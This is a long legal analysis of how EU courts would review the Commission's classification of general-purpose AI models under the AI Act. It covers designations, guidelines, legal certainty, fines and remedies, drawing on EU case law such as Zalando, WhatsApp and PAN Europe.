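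Both cases matter for systemic risk, which is also partly a forecast. If the Commission designated a model because it might help someone make a pathogen, a court would ask whether the tests support that conclusion and whether the evaluators knew enough biology, rather than estimate the probability itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs evaluations of general-purpose models, lets a provider object that an outside expert lacks the independence or expertise the AI Act requires.

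A 2025 judgment on titanium dioxide, a white pigment, shows how judges can go too far in checking a regulator's scientific assessment. The Commission had classified some powder forms as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled, relying heavily on one animal study. Manufacturers objected that the particles clump together and take up more room in the lungs, so the study might show only the effects of overloaded lungs. The General Court annulled the classification. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the appeal (2025), the higher court found that the General Court had exceeded its role by deciding for itself whether the experts had used an appropriate density for the particles. The higher court still upheld the annulment, because the experts had failed to take all the relevant factors into account.

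In an AI case, a judge could annul a designation if the Commission had ignored evidence that a benchmark's questions had leaked into the model's training data, but could not rule that one benchmark measures hacking ability better than another.

The Commission must also explain why it departs from its own scientific advisers. In *PAN Europe* (C-316/24 P, December 2025), the EU's food safety authority had identified four critical concerns about the insecticide cypermethrin, but the Commission renewed its approval with conditions. An environmental group asked it to reconsider, and it refused. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's case-law digest for February 2026, the judges repeated that the Commission has broad discretion in such assessments. They still annulled parts of the refusal, including one that relied on safety measures nobody had shown to be realistic. If the Commission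 designated a model against the advice of the AI Act's scientific panel, or dismissed a provider's arguments that the panel found convincing, it would need to give reasons that a court could follow.

### Which questions are legal and which are technical

The table sorts some disputes over the Act's model terms by how closely a court would probably examine the Commission's answer.

| Term | Judges decide for themselves | Judges check the Commission's assessment |
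|---|---|---|
| "Significant generality" | Does it require breadth across subjects? | How well does this protein model perform each of its tasks? |
| "High-impact capabilities" | Does the comparison use today's leading models or those at release? | Does the model match them on tests? |
| "Systemic risk" | Does "specific to" mean "found only in" or "arising from"? | How likely is the harm, and how far could it spread? |
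| Training compute | Does the training of merged models count once or several times? | Is an estimate of chip speed plausible? |

The hard cases are questions that could be classed as either legal or technical. Even if everyone agrees that "significant generality" requires many distinct tasks, and accepts the test results for ESM3, the protein model, somebody still has to decide whether four or five protein tasks are enough. The Commission would call this a technical assessment that needs expertise in AI. The developer would call it the application of a legal definition to agreed facts, which judges do every day.

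*British Aggregates* (C-487/06 P, 2008) helps the developer. The Commission had decided that a British tax on quarried sand, gravel and rock was not State aid, meaning a subsidy that EU law restricts. The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, reviewed that decision lightly. On appeal, the Court of Justice called State aid a legal concept based on objective factors and held that judges must in principle review its application comprehensively, with some room for deference where the Commission's assessments are technical or complex. "General-purpose AI model" is also a legal concept, and its definition in Article 3(63) gives the Commission no discretion over whether a model qualifies. A court could follow *British Aggregates* and defer to the Commission only on the measurements.

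Scholars also disagree about how to divide discretion. According to *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles*, some argue for keeping a traditional distinction between technical discretion, which is about knowing facts, and political discretion, which is about choosing. Article 52(4) contains both, because the Commission assesses a model's capabilities and then "may" designate it. A developer could challenge the assessment, but would find it much harder to challenge the Commission's choice to deal with its model before a rival's.

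The titanium dioxide case also shows that reviewing experts' work can require some scientific judgement. To fault the experts for ignoring the clumping of particles, the judges had to accept that clumping was relevant. The case raised a purely legal question too, which was whether a substance has the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer if only the build-up of tiny particles does the damage. The General Court said no, while Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta preferred a wider reading that protected health. The Court of Justice did not answer, because it could uphold the annulment without doing so. A first judgment on an AI designation could likewise rest on a gap in the Commission's file and leave the meaning of "high-impact capabilities" open.

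### What guidelines and the code of practice can do

The Commission's guidelines do not bind the EU courts, even on technical matters. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* nevertheless describes them as "a de facto standard for compliance", because they show how the authorities intend to enforce the Act. It also treats the 10^23 criterion as a rebuttable presumption, although the Commission removed that wording from the final text. This cautious reading can give the criterion more force in practice than the Commission gave it.

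Guidelines can partly bind the Commission itself. The Court explained in *Expedia* that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of conduct and announces that it will apply them. If it then departs from them without good reason, it may breach equal treatment or the protection of legitimate expectations, the principle that people may rely on an authority's clear assurances. Suppose the AI Office told two developers that their transcription models, each trained with 10^24 operations, were not general-purpose, and then pursued a third developer with the same kind of model. The third could rely on the guidelines to challenge the Office.

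This protection is limited. It works best where the Commission has discretion, as it does over State aid. Lexxion's *The Extent of the Discretion of the European Commission* attributes that wide discretion to the complex economic and social assessments involved. The Commission has no discretion over what Article 3(63) means. If the Court held that the definition covers models that the guidelines leave out, the guidelines could not keep those models outside the Act, though they might help a developer contest a fine for earlier conduct. The guidelines also contain exceptions, so the Commission can often depart from the 10^23 criterion without breaking them. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the Commission can also revise the guidelines on its own.

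A developer cannot ask the General Court to annul the guidelines, because they have no binding legal effects, but it can challenge a decision that applies them. A national court may also be able to ask the Court of Justice whether the guidelines are valid. In *FBF* (C-911/19, 2021), French banks objected to the European Banking Authority's guidelines on retail banking products. The Court held that nobody could bring an annulment action against those guidelines, but it reviewed their validity because a French court had asked it to.

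The code of practice is different because industry and other experts helped to write it and companies choose whether to sign. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards (technical standards that EU standards bodies write at the Commission's request) are available. Following those standards will create a presumption of compliance, but following the code will not. A court could therefore find that a signatory had met every commitment in the code and still breached Article 55. The Commission would find this harder to argue than a third party would, because it endorsed the code. A provider that doesn't sign may show compliance in another way, so a breach of the code is not automatically a breach of the Act.

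### Which acts a company can challenge

The Court of Justice clarified who can sue over which EU acts in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (C-97/23 P), decided on 10 February 2026. Ireland's data protection authority had investigated WhatsApp, and other national authorities objected to its draft decision. The European Data Protection Board, where those authorities sit together, settled the disagreement in July 2021 with a binding decision that found further infringements and required a higher fine. The Irish authority then fined WhatsApp €225 million. WhatsApp challenged the fine in Ireland and the Board's decision in the EU's General Court. The General Court dismissed the challenge to the Board's decision as inadmissible, partly because it saw that decision as an intermediate step.

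The Court of Justice overturned that order. An act is open to challenge if it has binding legal effects on anyone other than its author, even if that is not the person suing. An intermediate measure normally fails this test, but the Board's decision passed because it definitively settled the Board's position on the disputed points. The Board's decision also concerned WhatsApp directly, because it changed the company's legal position and left the Irish authority no discretion on those points. The case went back to the General Court, which must now decide whether the Board was right.

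Under that approach, the main steps in an AI Act investigation would probably divide as follows:

| Step | Open to challenge? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel | No | The Commission can ignore it |
| Designation of a model | Yes | It imposes duties on the provider |
| Rejection of arguments against the 10^25 presumption | Yes | It settles the classification |
| Opening of proceedings for a fine | Probably not | It prepares a later decision |
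| Decision demanding access to a model | Probably yes | The provider must comply at once |
| Interim ban on making a model available | Yes | It takes effect before any final decision |

The implementing regulation gives the last two steps practical force. The Commission may demand access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) and source code, and may ask for the same access as the provider's own employees. In urgent cases, it may also order interim measures before formally opening proceedings if there appears to be an infringement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026.

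### An imagined challenge to a designation

Suppose the Commission notifies a developer on 1 March 2027 that it has designated its model, which took only 6 × 10^24 operations to train. The decision relies on tests in programming, biology and hacking. The developer has two months to sue, plus ten days that the EU courts' rules add for distance, so the deadline is 11 May. Article 52(5) allows a request for reassessment only after six months, so in practice the developer would have to sue first and ask for reassessment later.

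#### The duties apply in the meantime

An annulment action does not suspend the decision, so the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report incidents while the case continues. The developer could ask the president of the General Court for a suspension. It would have to show that its case is plausible on its face and that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and the president would weigh that harm against the public interest.

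Amazon sought to suspend its duty under the Digital Services Act (DSA) to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements. The president of the General Court suspended the duty in 2023, but the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that order in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious harm, but gave more weight to the risk of delaying the law's aims for several years. An AI developer would have a weaker case for suspension, because most of its reports would go confidentially to the AI Office, whereas Amazon's archive would be public.

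#### The arguments

The developer would probably begin with procedure. The implementing regulation gives a provider that faces a fine access to the Commission's file and at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. Those rules don't cover designations, but the developer should still get a hearing. The Digital Markets Act's article on the right to be heard doesn't mention decisions like Meta's designation either. In *Meta Platforms v Commission* (T-1078/23, June 2026), the General Court held that the EU courts must protect the right anyway, but found that the Commission had not infringed it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest for June 2026.

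The court would next interpret the Act. If the Commission had compared the model only with the leading models of early 2025, the developer could argue that Article 3(64) requires a comparison with current models, and the court would review that question in full.

The test results would be the hardest part of a designation to challenge. The developer might show that its own tests placed the model lower, but a difference of expert opinion is not a manifest error. It would have a better chance if it showed that the Commission had overlooked something. In *Meta*, the General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace, where users buy and sell goods. Meta had limited listings per user in July 2023 to stop businesses from trading on the service. The Commission designated it that September without properly explaining why the change made no difference, and also looked at the wrong period.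 An AI designation could fail in the same way if the Commission tested one version of a model and ignored a later version that had replaced it before the decision.

If the Commission withdrew the designation during the case, the developer might still be entitled to a judgment. Meta kept a legal interest in its case after the Commission repealed the Marketplace designation in April 2025, because the repeal applied only to the future. The General Court reached a similar result in October 2026 in *Technius* (T-134/24), a case about the designation of an online platform under the DSA. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists the company's continuing interest in the action among the points decided. This could matter more for AI models than for platforms, because models age quickly.

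#### Annulment and appeal

If the developer won, the designation would be void from the start. The Commission could correct the fault and adopt a new designation, so a win based on the Commission's poor reasoning might last only a few months. A win on the meaning of Article 3(64) would matter much more, because it would affect every later designation.

Either side could appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. The judges would reconsider what "the most advanced models" means, and whether the General Court had gone too far in reviewing the science, as it did in the titanium dioxide case. They would not reassess the test results unless the General Court had distorted them. They could give final judgment themselves, as in *PAN Europe*, or send the case back, as in *WhatsApp*.

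An appeal would not normally put a designation back into effect after the General Court had annulled it. But under the Court's statute, if someone appeals the annulment of a regulation, the regulation stays in force until the appeal fails. So if the Commission lowered the 10^25 threshold by delegated regulation and lost in the General Court, the lower threshold could remain in place during an appeal.

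#### Who else could sue

To challenge a designation, anyone other than the addressee must normally show that it concerns them directly and individually. A company that builds on the model would probably fail, even if the developer raised its prices as a result, because the designation places no duties on that company. A rival that wanted the Commission to designate a competitor's model would have similar trouble. Outsiders can also miss the two-month deadline for bringing a challenge. The Court held in *WhatsApp* that publication on an official website starts this period if EU legislation provides for that publication, and the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

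Public interest groups have even less access to the courts. PAN Europe could sue because an EU law lets environmental organisations ask the Commission to review its decisions and then challenge a refusal. The AI Act has no similar provision. General rules are easier to challenge. Manufacturers and users of titanium dioxide challenged a delegated regulation, and AI developers could try the same if the Commission changed the compute threshold.

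### If the dispute starts in a national court

If a Dutch software company sues a model's developer for technical information under Article 53, and the developer answers that its model is not general-purpose, a Dutch judge has to interpret Article 3(63). The judge should probably consider the Commission's guidelines. In a note on State aid, KPMG Law says that national courts are not bound by the Commission's later opinions on how to carry out its decisions, but must take them into account under the duty of loyal cooperation.

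The Dutch judge can interpret the Act but cannot declare a Commission decision invalid. The Court of Justice reserved that power for itself in *Foto-Frost* (314/85, 1987). If the Commission had designated the model and the developer had challenged the designation in Luxembourg, *WhatsApp* indicates that the judge should normally wait for the outcome or ask the Court of Justice whether the designation is valid. Under *TWD* (C-188/92, 1994), a developer that clearly could have sued in Luxembourg but missed the deadline cannot contest the decision's validity in a national court.

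National judges will also review how their own authorities classify high-risk systems, and they may differ in how they approach technical evidence. ACA-Europe's *Redefining the Terms and Limits of Judicial Review* (2026), a report for a seminar of supreme administrative courts in Leipzig, drew on 31 national reports about highly technical disputes. Even if every country defined "high-risk" the same way, one court could uphold a classification that another would reject after examining the evidence more closely.

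#### When a supreme court refuses to refer

If the case reached the Dutch Supreme Court, it would have to refer any unsettled question of interpretation to the Court of Justice, unless a *CILFIT* exception applied. Questions about the AI Act still go to the Court of Justice, although the General Court now answers national courts' questions in some fields, such as VAT and customs. In *Centro Petroli Roma* (C-386/24, June 2026), the Court of Justice repeated that a supreme court which considers the answer obvious must explain why, taking account of the risk of diverging judgments in the EU. The supreme court need not prove that courts elsewhere would agree. The Court of Justice also held that judges who give reasons cannot be personally liable merely for refusing to refer.

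The state may be liable instead. *Liability for infringement of EU law* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarises two cases on this point that the Court decided on 8 September 2026. In one, a Romanian farmer lost his claim for agricultural aid after a court refused to refer his case to the Court of Justice. In the other, employees of the airline Air Atlantis lost their jobs in 1993, and Portugal's Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2009 without a reference. To obtain compensation, a claimant must show that the state breached a rule intended to give individuals rights, that the breach was sufficiently serious and that it directly caused the loss.

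The farmer could not succeed, because failing to refer is not enough by itself and the rule on measuring his land existed only to protect the EU's finances. The airline employees had a much better case, since the directive on business transfers protects workers. The Court pointed to earlier case law that already showed the right answer, to the failure to refer, and to a similar question then pending in Luxembourg, but left the final decision to the Portuguese judges.

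Some of the AI Act's provisions fit the Portuguese case better than others. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, and Article 53 requires model providers to inform the companies that build on their models, so both seem meant to benefit particular people or businesses. Article 55 fits less clearly because it protects the public at large. In *JP* (C-61/21, 2022), a Paris resident sought compensation for illness he blamed on polluted air, and the Court held that the EU's air quality limits did not give individuals rights whose breach could entitle them to compensation.

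A supreme court that misread the AI Act today would also be unlikely to commit a serious breach by departing from earlier case law, because there is none on the model terms. Ignoring a pending reference would be riskier. For example, if a supreme court decides whether an expert's software is high-risk without referring the question while *DZI* is before the Court, that decision could later be used as evidence against its state.

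## Legal certainty for developers and regulators

There is no judgment yet on the AI Act's terms on AI models, so a developer that misreads one of these terms will want to argue that the law was too unclear to follow. It would rely on legal certainty, the principle that EU rules must be clear and precise enough for people to know their obligations and act accordingly. The principle is stricter for penalties, because Article 49 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone for conduct that was not an offence at the time. The Court of Justice concludes from this that people must be able to work out from the law, if necessary with the help of earlier judgments, what could make them liable and how heavy the penalty could be.

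Article 49 of the EU Charter refers to criminal offences, but the Court also applies it to some fines classed as administrative. In *BAJI Trans* (C-544/23, 2025), Slovak inspectors had fined a lorry driver under the rules on tachographs, the devices that record driving time, and EU lawmakers later exempted lorries like his. The Court held that he could benefit from the milder rule, even on appeal, if the fine was criminal in nature. Fines under Article 101 of the AI Act can reach 3% of a model provider's worldwide turnover and are meant to deter, so a court would probably apply Article 49 to them too. A developer might then benefit if lawmakers narrowed a definition while its case was still in court.

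### Why vague terms usually survive

Legal certainty is a strong argument against rules that people could not have known about. In *Heinrich* (C-345/06, 2009), staff ordered a passenger off a plane in Vienna because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The list of forbidden items was in an annex to an EU regulation. The EU had never published the annex, so the Court held that it could not bind him.

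A legal certainty challenge rarely succeeds against a published rule that is merely vague. In *Intertanko* (C-308/06, 2008), shipping associations challenged a directive that required member states to penalise pollution caused by "serious negligence", a term the directive did not define. The Court interpreted the term as a patent breach of the duty of care and upheld the directive. It reasoned that lawmakers could not have described every kind of careless discharge in advance, and that national legal systems already used the concept. The first reason applies to AI at least as well as to shipping, although a developer could argue that the second does not, because "general-purpose AI model" is a new term and lawyers have worked with negligence for centuries. Judges also have a practical reason to interpret the definition of that term rather than strike it down, since striking it down would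 release every provider from its duties.

The Court expects companies to take advice on vague rules. *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005) concerned a cartel of district heating pipe makers. The Commission had calculated their fines under guidelines it adopted after the cartel ended, and the companies complained that they could not have foreseen the result. The Court accepted that Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the model for Article 49, can rule out a new interpretation of an offence if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. But a rule can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, especially if they are professionals, who can take special care in assessing the risks of their business. The companies lost because they should have expected that the Commission might raise its fines.

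*AC-Treuhand* (C-194/14 P, 2015) shows how much foresight the Court expects. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, had organised meetings for cartels of companies making additives for plastics. It did not make or sell these products, and argued that the ban on agreements restricting competition did not clearly cover a mere organiser. Advocate General Nils Wahl agreed that the ban did not apply to it, but the Court upheld fines of €348,000. The EU courts had not ruled on a consultancy's liability when the meetings took place, but the Court held that AC-Treuhand should have expected, with advice if necessary, that its conduct might be illegal.

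It is awkward to call an interpretation foreseeable when a member of the Court rejected it. The judgment makes more sense if companies need only foresee the risk that the Court will adopt an interpretation. On that view, a developer cannot defend itself by showing that good lawyers disagree about "significant generality", because their disagreement shows that the risk was foreseeable.

### Zalando's complaint about counting users

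Zalando relied on the same principle when it challenged its designation under the Digital Services Act. It argued that the rules for counting monthly "active recipients" were too imprecise. A platform needs 45 million of them to be designated. The Commission could have set a counting method by delegated act but had not, as Euronews (2025) reported. On its corporate website, Zalando complained that some platforms reported all visitors and others only logged-in customers. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act* adds that platforms often counted only people who stayed for a minimum time, which ranged from 3 to 45 seconds. Zalando had chosen a minimum of 10 seconds.

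Zalando's estimate shows how much the counting method matters. Outside sellers accounted for 37% of the value of goods sold on its site, so Zalando counted only 37% of its 83.3 million users, or about 30.8 million. That would have put it well below the threshold.

In September 2025 the General Court rejected Zalando's legal certainty argument, for reasons set out in the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of the case. Zalando relied on the German version of the law, which seemed to count only users with their "Sitz" (seat or domicile) in the EU and did not define that term. The judges answered that the other language versions refer to where users are when they see the content, and that Zalando had itself applied that test correctly. Zalando also argued that the law allowed platforms to underestimate their user numbers, for example when users refused cookies. The judges held that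 each platform must choose a reliable method that does not leave out real users, even if that means counting some people twice or including automated visitors it cannot filter out.

According to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the judges held that legal certainty does not require a rule to remove all doubt. They found that neither the missing delegated act nor the more detailed counting rules in the Digital Markets Act made the threshold unlawful. They also saw differences between platforms' methods as possible failures by those platforms, not as a defect in the law. This last point is open to criticism, because a company cannot tell whether a rival's 45-second minimum is a mistake or a permissible choice until a regulator or court examines it.

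A week later, the same court limited what the Commission can do when lawmakers have left the method open. In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (T-55/24) and *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), it annulled decisions setting the fees that the platforms pay for their supervision. The Commission had set out its own method of counting users in decisions addressed to the individual companies, when it should have used a delegated act. Together, the judgments let the Commission leave the method to companies, but require it to use the proper legal form if it imposes one.

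Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists six grounds, including legal certainty and the claim that the General Court reversed the burden of proof. The case (C-724/25 P) appeared to be pending in early December 2026. In *Technius*, the company behind the adult website Stripchat also challenged the same threshold on legal certainty grounds before the General Court, according to InfoEUROPA's summary of the issues. The court upheld that designation in October 2026 (Baldari, 2026, *Il Tribunale UE conferma*).

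A developer that called the AI Act's compute threshold too vague would probably get a similar answer. It would have to choose a reliable way to estimate its training operations and make sure the method did not underestimate them. The analogy is much weaker for "a wide range of distinct tasks", because a developer cannot measure whether its model qualifies.

### When the Commission can fine a developer

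Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a model provider only if it infringed the Act "intentionally or negligently". EU competition law uses the same words, and the Court of Justice reads them strictly. In *Schenker* (C-681/11, 2013), Austrian freight companies had coordinated their prices. A law firm had advised them that the arrangement was legal, and an Austrian court had classed it as a minor cartel. The Court of Justice held that neither the advice nor the ruling protected the companies from a fine if they could not have been unaware that their conduct restricted competition, even if they did not know that it broke the law.

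A developer can therefore be fined in principle for following a reasonable reading that a court later rejects. But *Schenker* is hard to apply to the AI Act. Competitors who agree on prices know that they are limiting competition, whatever their lawyers tell them. The provider of a protein model that publishes no training summary does something wrong only if the model is general-purpose, which is the point in dispute. A developer that took advice, tested its model and recorded why it thought the definition did not apply could argue that it was not negligent. The Commission would cite *AC-Treuhand* and answer that a careful company would have foreseen the risk and asked the AI Office. The Commission would have a strong case if the developer had kept to its own reading after learning that the Office disagreed.

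Unclear law has often led to smaller fines. In an earlier case in 2003, the Commission fined the consultancy AC-Treuhand only €1,000 because its legal position was new. It fined Deutsche Post the same amount in 2001 for holding up mail from Britain, since German courts had supported the company's view. In *AKZO*, the Court of Justice cut the fine from 10 million to 7.5 million ecus (the euro's predecessor), partly because the law on that type of conduct was unsettled. Google, however, argued that no earlier case had made clear that favouring its own shopping service in search results was illegal, but still had to pay €2.4 billion, and the Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. The EU courts could also reduce fines for unclear law under Article 101 of the AI Act, which lets them cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

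#### Relying on the Commission's own guidelines

A developer that followed the Commission's guidelines has a better defence than the Austrian freight companies had, because the Commission is the authority that enforces the model rules. EU law protects legitimate expectations if the competent authority gave precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. The protection depends on which passage of the guidelines the developer relied on. The example that excludes models that only transcribe speech comes close to such an assurance, but the 10^23 criterion does not, because it allows exceptions.

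If the Court later held that transcription models are general-purpose, their providers would have to comply with the rules for such models, but it would be very hard to call them negligent for having relied on the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines would protect providers less against private claims. A software company that had lost money because it never received a model's documentation could argue that the developer had always been obliged to provide it, and no rule of EU law makes the customer bear the loss caused by the Commission's mistake.

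The later start of fines also limits the risk, because Article 101 began to apply a year after the duties. Fining a breach that ended before August 2026 would impose a penalty that did not apply at the time, contrary to Article 49 of the Charter. If a breach continued past that date, the Commission should be able to punish only the later part.

### Judgments that reach back in time

When the Court of Justice interprets a provision, it explains what the provision has meant since it took effect (*Denkavit italiana*, 61/79, 1980). If the Court ruled in 2030 that protein models can be general-purpose AI models, the Act's duties for general-purpose models would have applied to providers of qualifying protein models since August 2025, or since August 2027 for those placed on the market before August 2025.

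The Court can limit this effect, but seldom does. In *Defrenne* (43/75, 1976), a Belgian flight attendant had earned less than male colleagues doing the same work. The Court held that she could rely directly on the treaty's rule on equal pay, which dated from 1957. Governments warned that employers could face ruinous claims, and the Commission had added to the confusion by not acting against member states that ignored the rule. The Court therefore allowed claims for past pay only from workers who had already started legal proceedings.

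An AI developer could argue that the Commission's guidelines had misled companies in a similar way. But the Court also requires a risk of serious difficulties, and missing documentation would be a much smaller problem than two decades of back pay. And it limits the effect of an interpretation only in the first judgment that gives it. Only the parties, governments and certain EU institutions can submit arguments in a preliminary ruling, so a developer that did not take part in the national case might be unable to ask for a limit before the Court had ruled.

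The EU courts took an average of 18.2 months per case in 2025 and had 2,489 cases pending at the end of the year, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Annual Report 2025*. The institution's *Judicial activities* gives an average of 16.7 months for the Court of Justice and 18.9 months for the General Court, or 16 months for the General Court if 404 nearly identical cases count as one.

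If its case took the average time, the imagined developer whose model the Commission designated in March 2027 would get a General Court judgment around December 2028 and a final one around July 2030. The real wait could be longer, because the averages include many routine disputes, such as those over trade marks. The disputed model would probably be obsolete by then, but the courts' interpretation of the terms would still affect its successors. An appeal would also be unlikely to succeed, since the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's decision in only 24 of the 156 appeals it closed in 2025.

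### What a regulator can lose

Regulators also suffer from unclear law. Annulment works retroactively, so a single ruling can undo years of supervision, as *Illumina* did. If the Court held that image generators perform only one task, the AI Office would have had no basis for supervising their providers under the model rules, and companies building on those models would have had no right to the developers' documentation.

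Two rules limit the effects of an annulment. The EU courts can keep an annulled act in force for a time. In the fee cases, the General Court did this for up to 12 months from the date the judgments became final, so that the Commission could replace the decisions. Decisions that nobody challenged also remain valid. In *AssiDomän Kraft* (C-310/97 P, 1999), Swedish wood pulp producers had paid their cartel fines while other producers went to court and won. When the Swedish companies asked for their money back, the Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to reopen their case. This protects the regulator, but it also gives every developer a reason to challenge a fine in case a rival later wins.

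Fear of such a defeat could discourage enforcement. The AI Office could concentrate on large chatbot models, which nobody doubts are general-purpose, and leave protein models and heavily modified models alone. It could also settle, because Article 93 lets the Commission accept binding commitments from providers of models with systemic risk and close the matter. Both sides might prefer a settlement to a judgment, but other developers would learn nothing from it about what the terms mean.

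Losing a case need not end enforcement, however. Less than two months after *Illumina*, the Commission agreed to examine Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai at the request of Italy, whose national law allows it to review some deals below the usual thresholds. The judgment meant that the Commission could review fewer deals, but with more confidence in its power to do so. A regulator that avoids cases it might lose may also let companies' narrow readings of the law become normal practice, which makes them harder to challenge later.

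### Four ways to reduce the uncertainty

| Remedy | What it can settle | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Any term, with binding effect | About eight months from proposal to entry into force for the 2026 amendment | Needs political agreement |
| Delegated act | The compute threshold and criteria for systemic risk | Months, including three for objections | Cannot change the definitions |
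| Guidelines | How the Commission will apply a term | About three months from consultation to publication in 2025 | Do not bind the courts |
| Early test case | Any term on which the result depends | About 19 months on average in the General Court | Judges may decide on another ground |

An amendment is the best way to add a missing rule, such as one making companies responsible for the risks of powerful models they use only internally, but it is a poor way to settle whether translation is one task or many, because any answer would soon need another amendment. The Commission could add benchmarks for systemic risk through a delegated act, and the fee judgments are a reason to do so if it wants the benchmarks to be binding. The *Zalando* judgment may weaken its incentive to adopt one. A&L Goodbody thinks the judgment reduces the pressure on the Commission to set a counting method for platforms,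 because designations can survive without one.

An early test case is the only way to get a binding ruling on the existing wording. The Commission could choose a developer with good lawyers and well-documented facts, classify its model by formal decision and impose a token fine or none. The first *AC-Treuhand* case roughly followed this pattern. The Commission fined the consultancy €1,000, the General Court confirmed in 2008 that a consultancy could be liable, and the Commission imposed larger fines on the same company the following year. The judgment came almost five years after the first decision, but a fast-track procedure could shorten the wait, as it did for ByteDance. A developer might welcome such a case because it would learn its obligations without risking 3% of its turnover.

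### Fixed numbers or open standards

The main argument for fixed numbers, such as the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning, is that they are predictable. They also make it harder for the regulator to apply a different threshold to a company it dislikes. They fit well with Article 49 of the EU Charter, because a company that knows it has crossed a threshold can hardly claim that the penalty was unforeseeable.

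*Zalando* shows that a numerical threshold can still leave much uncertainty. The parties there agreed that the threshold was 45 million but disputed whom to count. The AI Act has the same counting problem with merged models and synthetic training data. Compute thresholds also become outdated and give companies a reason to stop just short of them.

Open standards adapt better to new techniques, but they burden those who must interpret them in the meantime. Louis Kaplow argues in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that precise rules take more work to draft and open standards take more work to apply, so rules are worth the effort when many people have to use them often. This suggests that different parts of the AI Act call for different approaches. Few companies train the most capable models. They can afford testing and legal advice, and the AI Office can examine each model individually, so an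 open standard suits them fairly well. Thousands of companies may fine-tune a model, and for most of them a simple numerical threshold is worth some inaccuracy.

A numerical threshold and a legal definition can also work together. Developers can use the presumption at 10^25 operations to know when to notify the Commission, while disputed cases are decided under the definition of systemic risk. How strict the presumption is then depends on how hard it is to rebut, which the ByteDance appeal may help to settle.

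For models near the threshold, it might be fairer for the Commission to classify the model first and fine the provider only for breaches after that decision. Article 101 does not require this, and the AI Office would have a serious objection to making it a fixed rule, because a developer that knew it had a dangerous model below the threshold could stay silent, contrary to its duty to notify the Commission, and face no fine for harm done before anyone noticed. The Commission could meet that objection by fining earlier conduct only if the provider hid test results or had no plausible reading of the Act to rely on.
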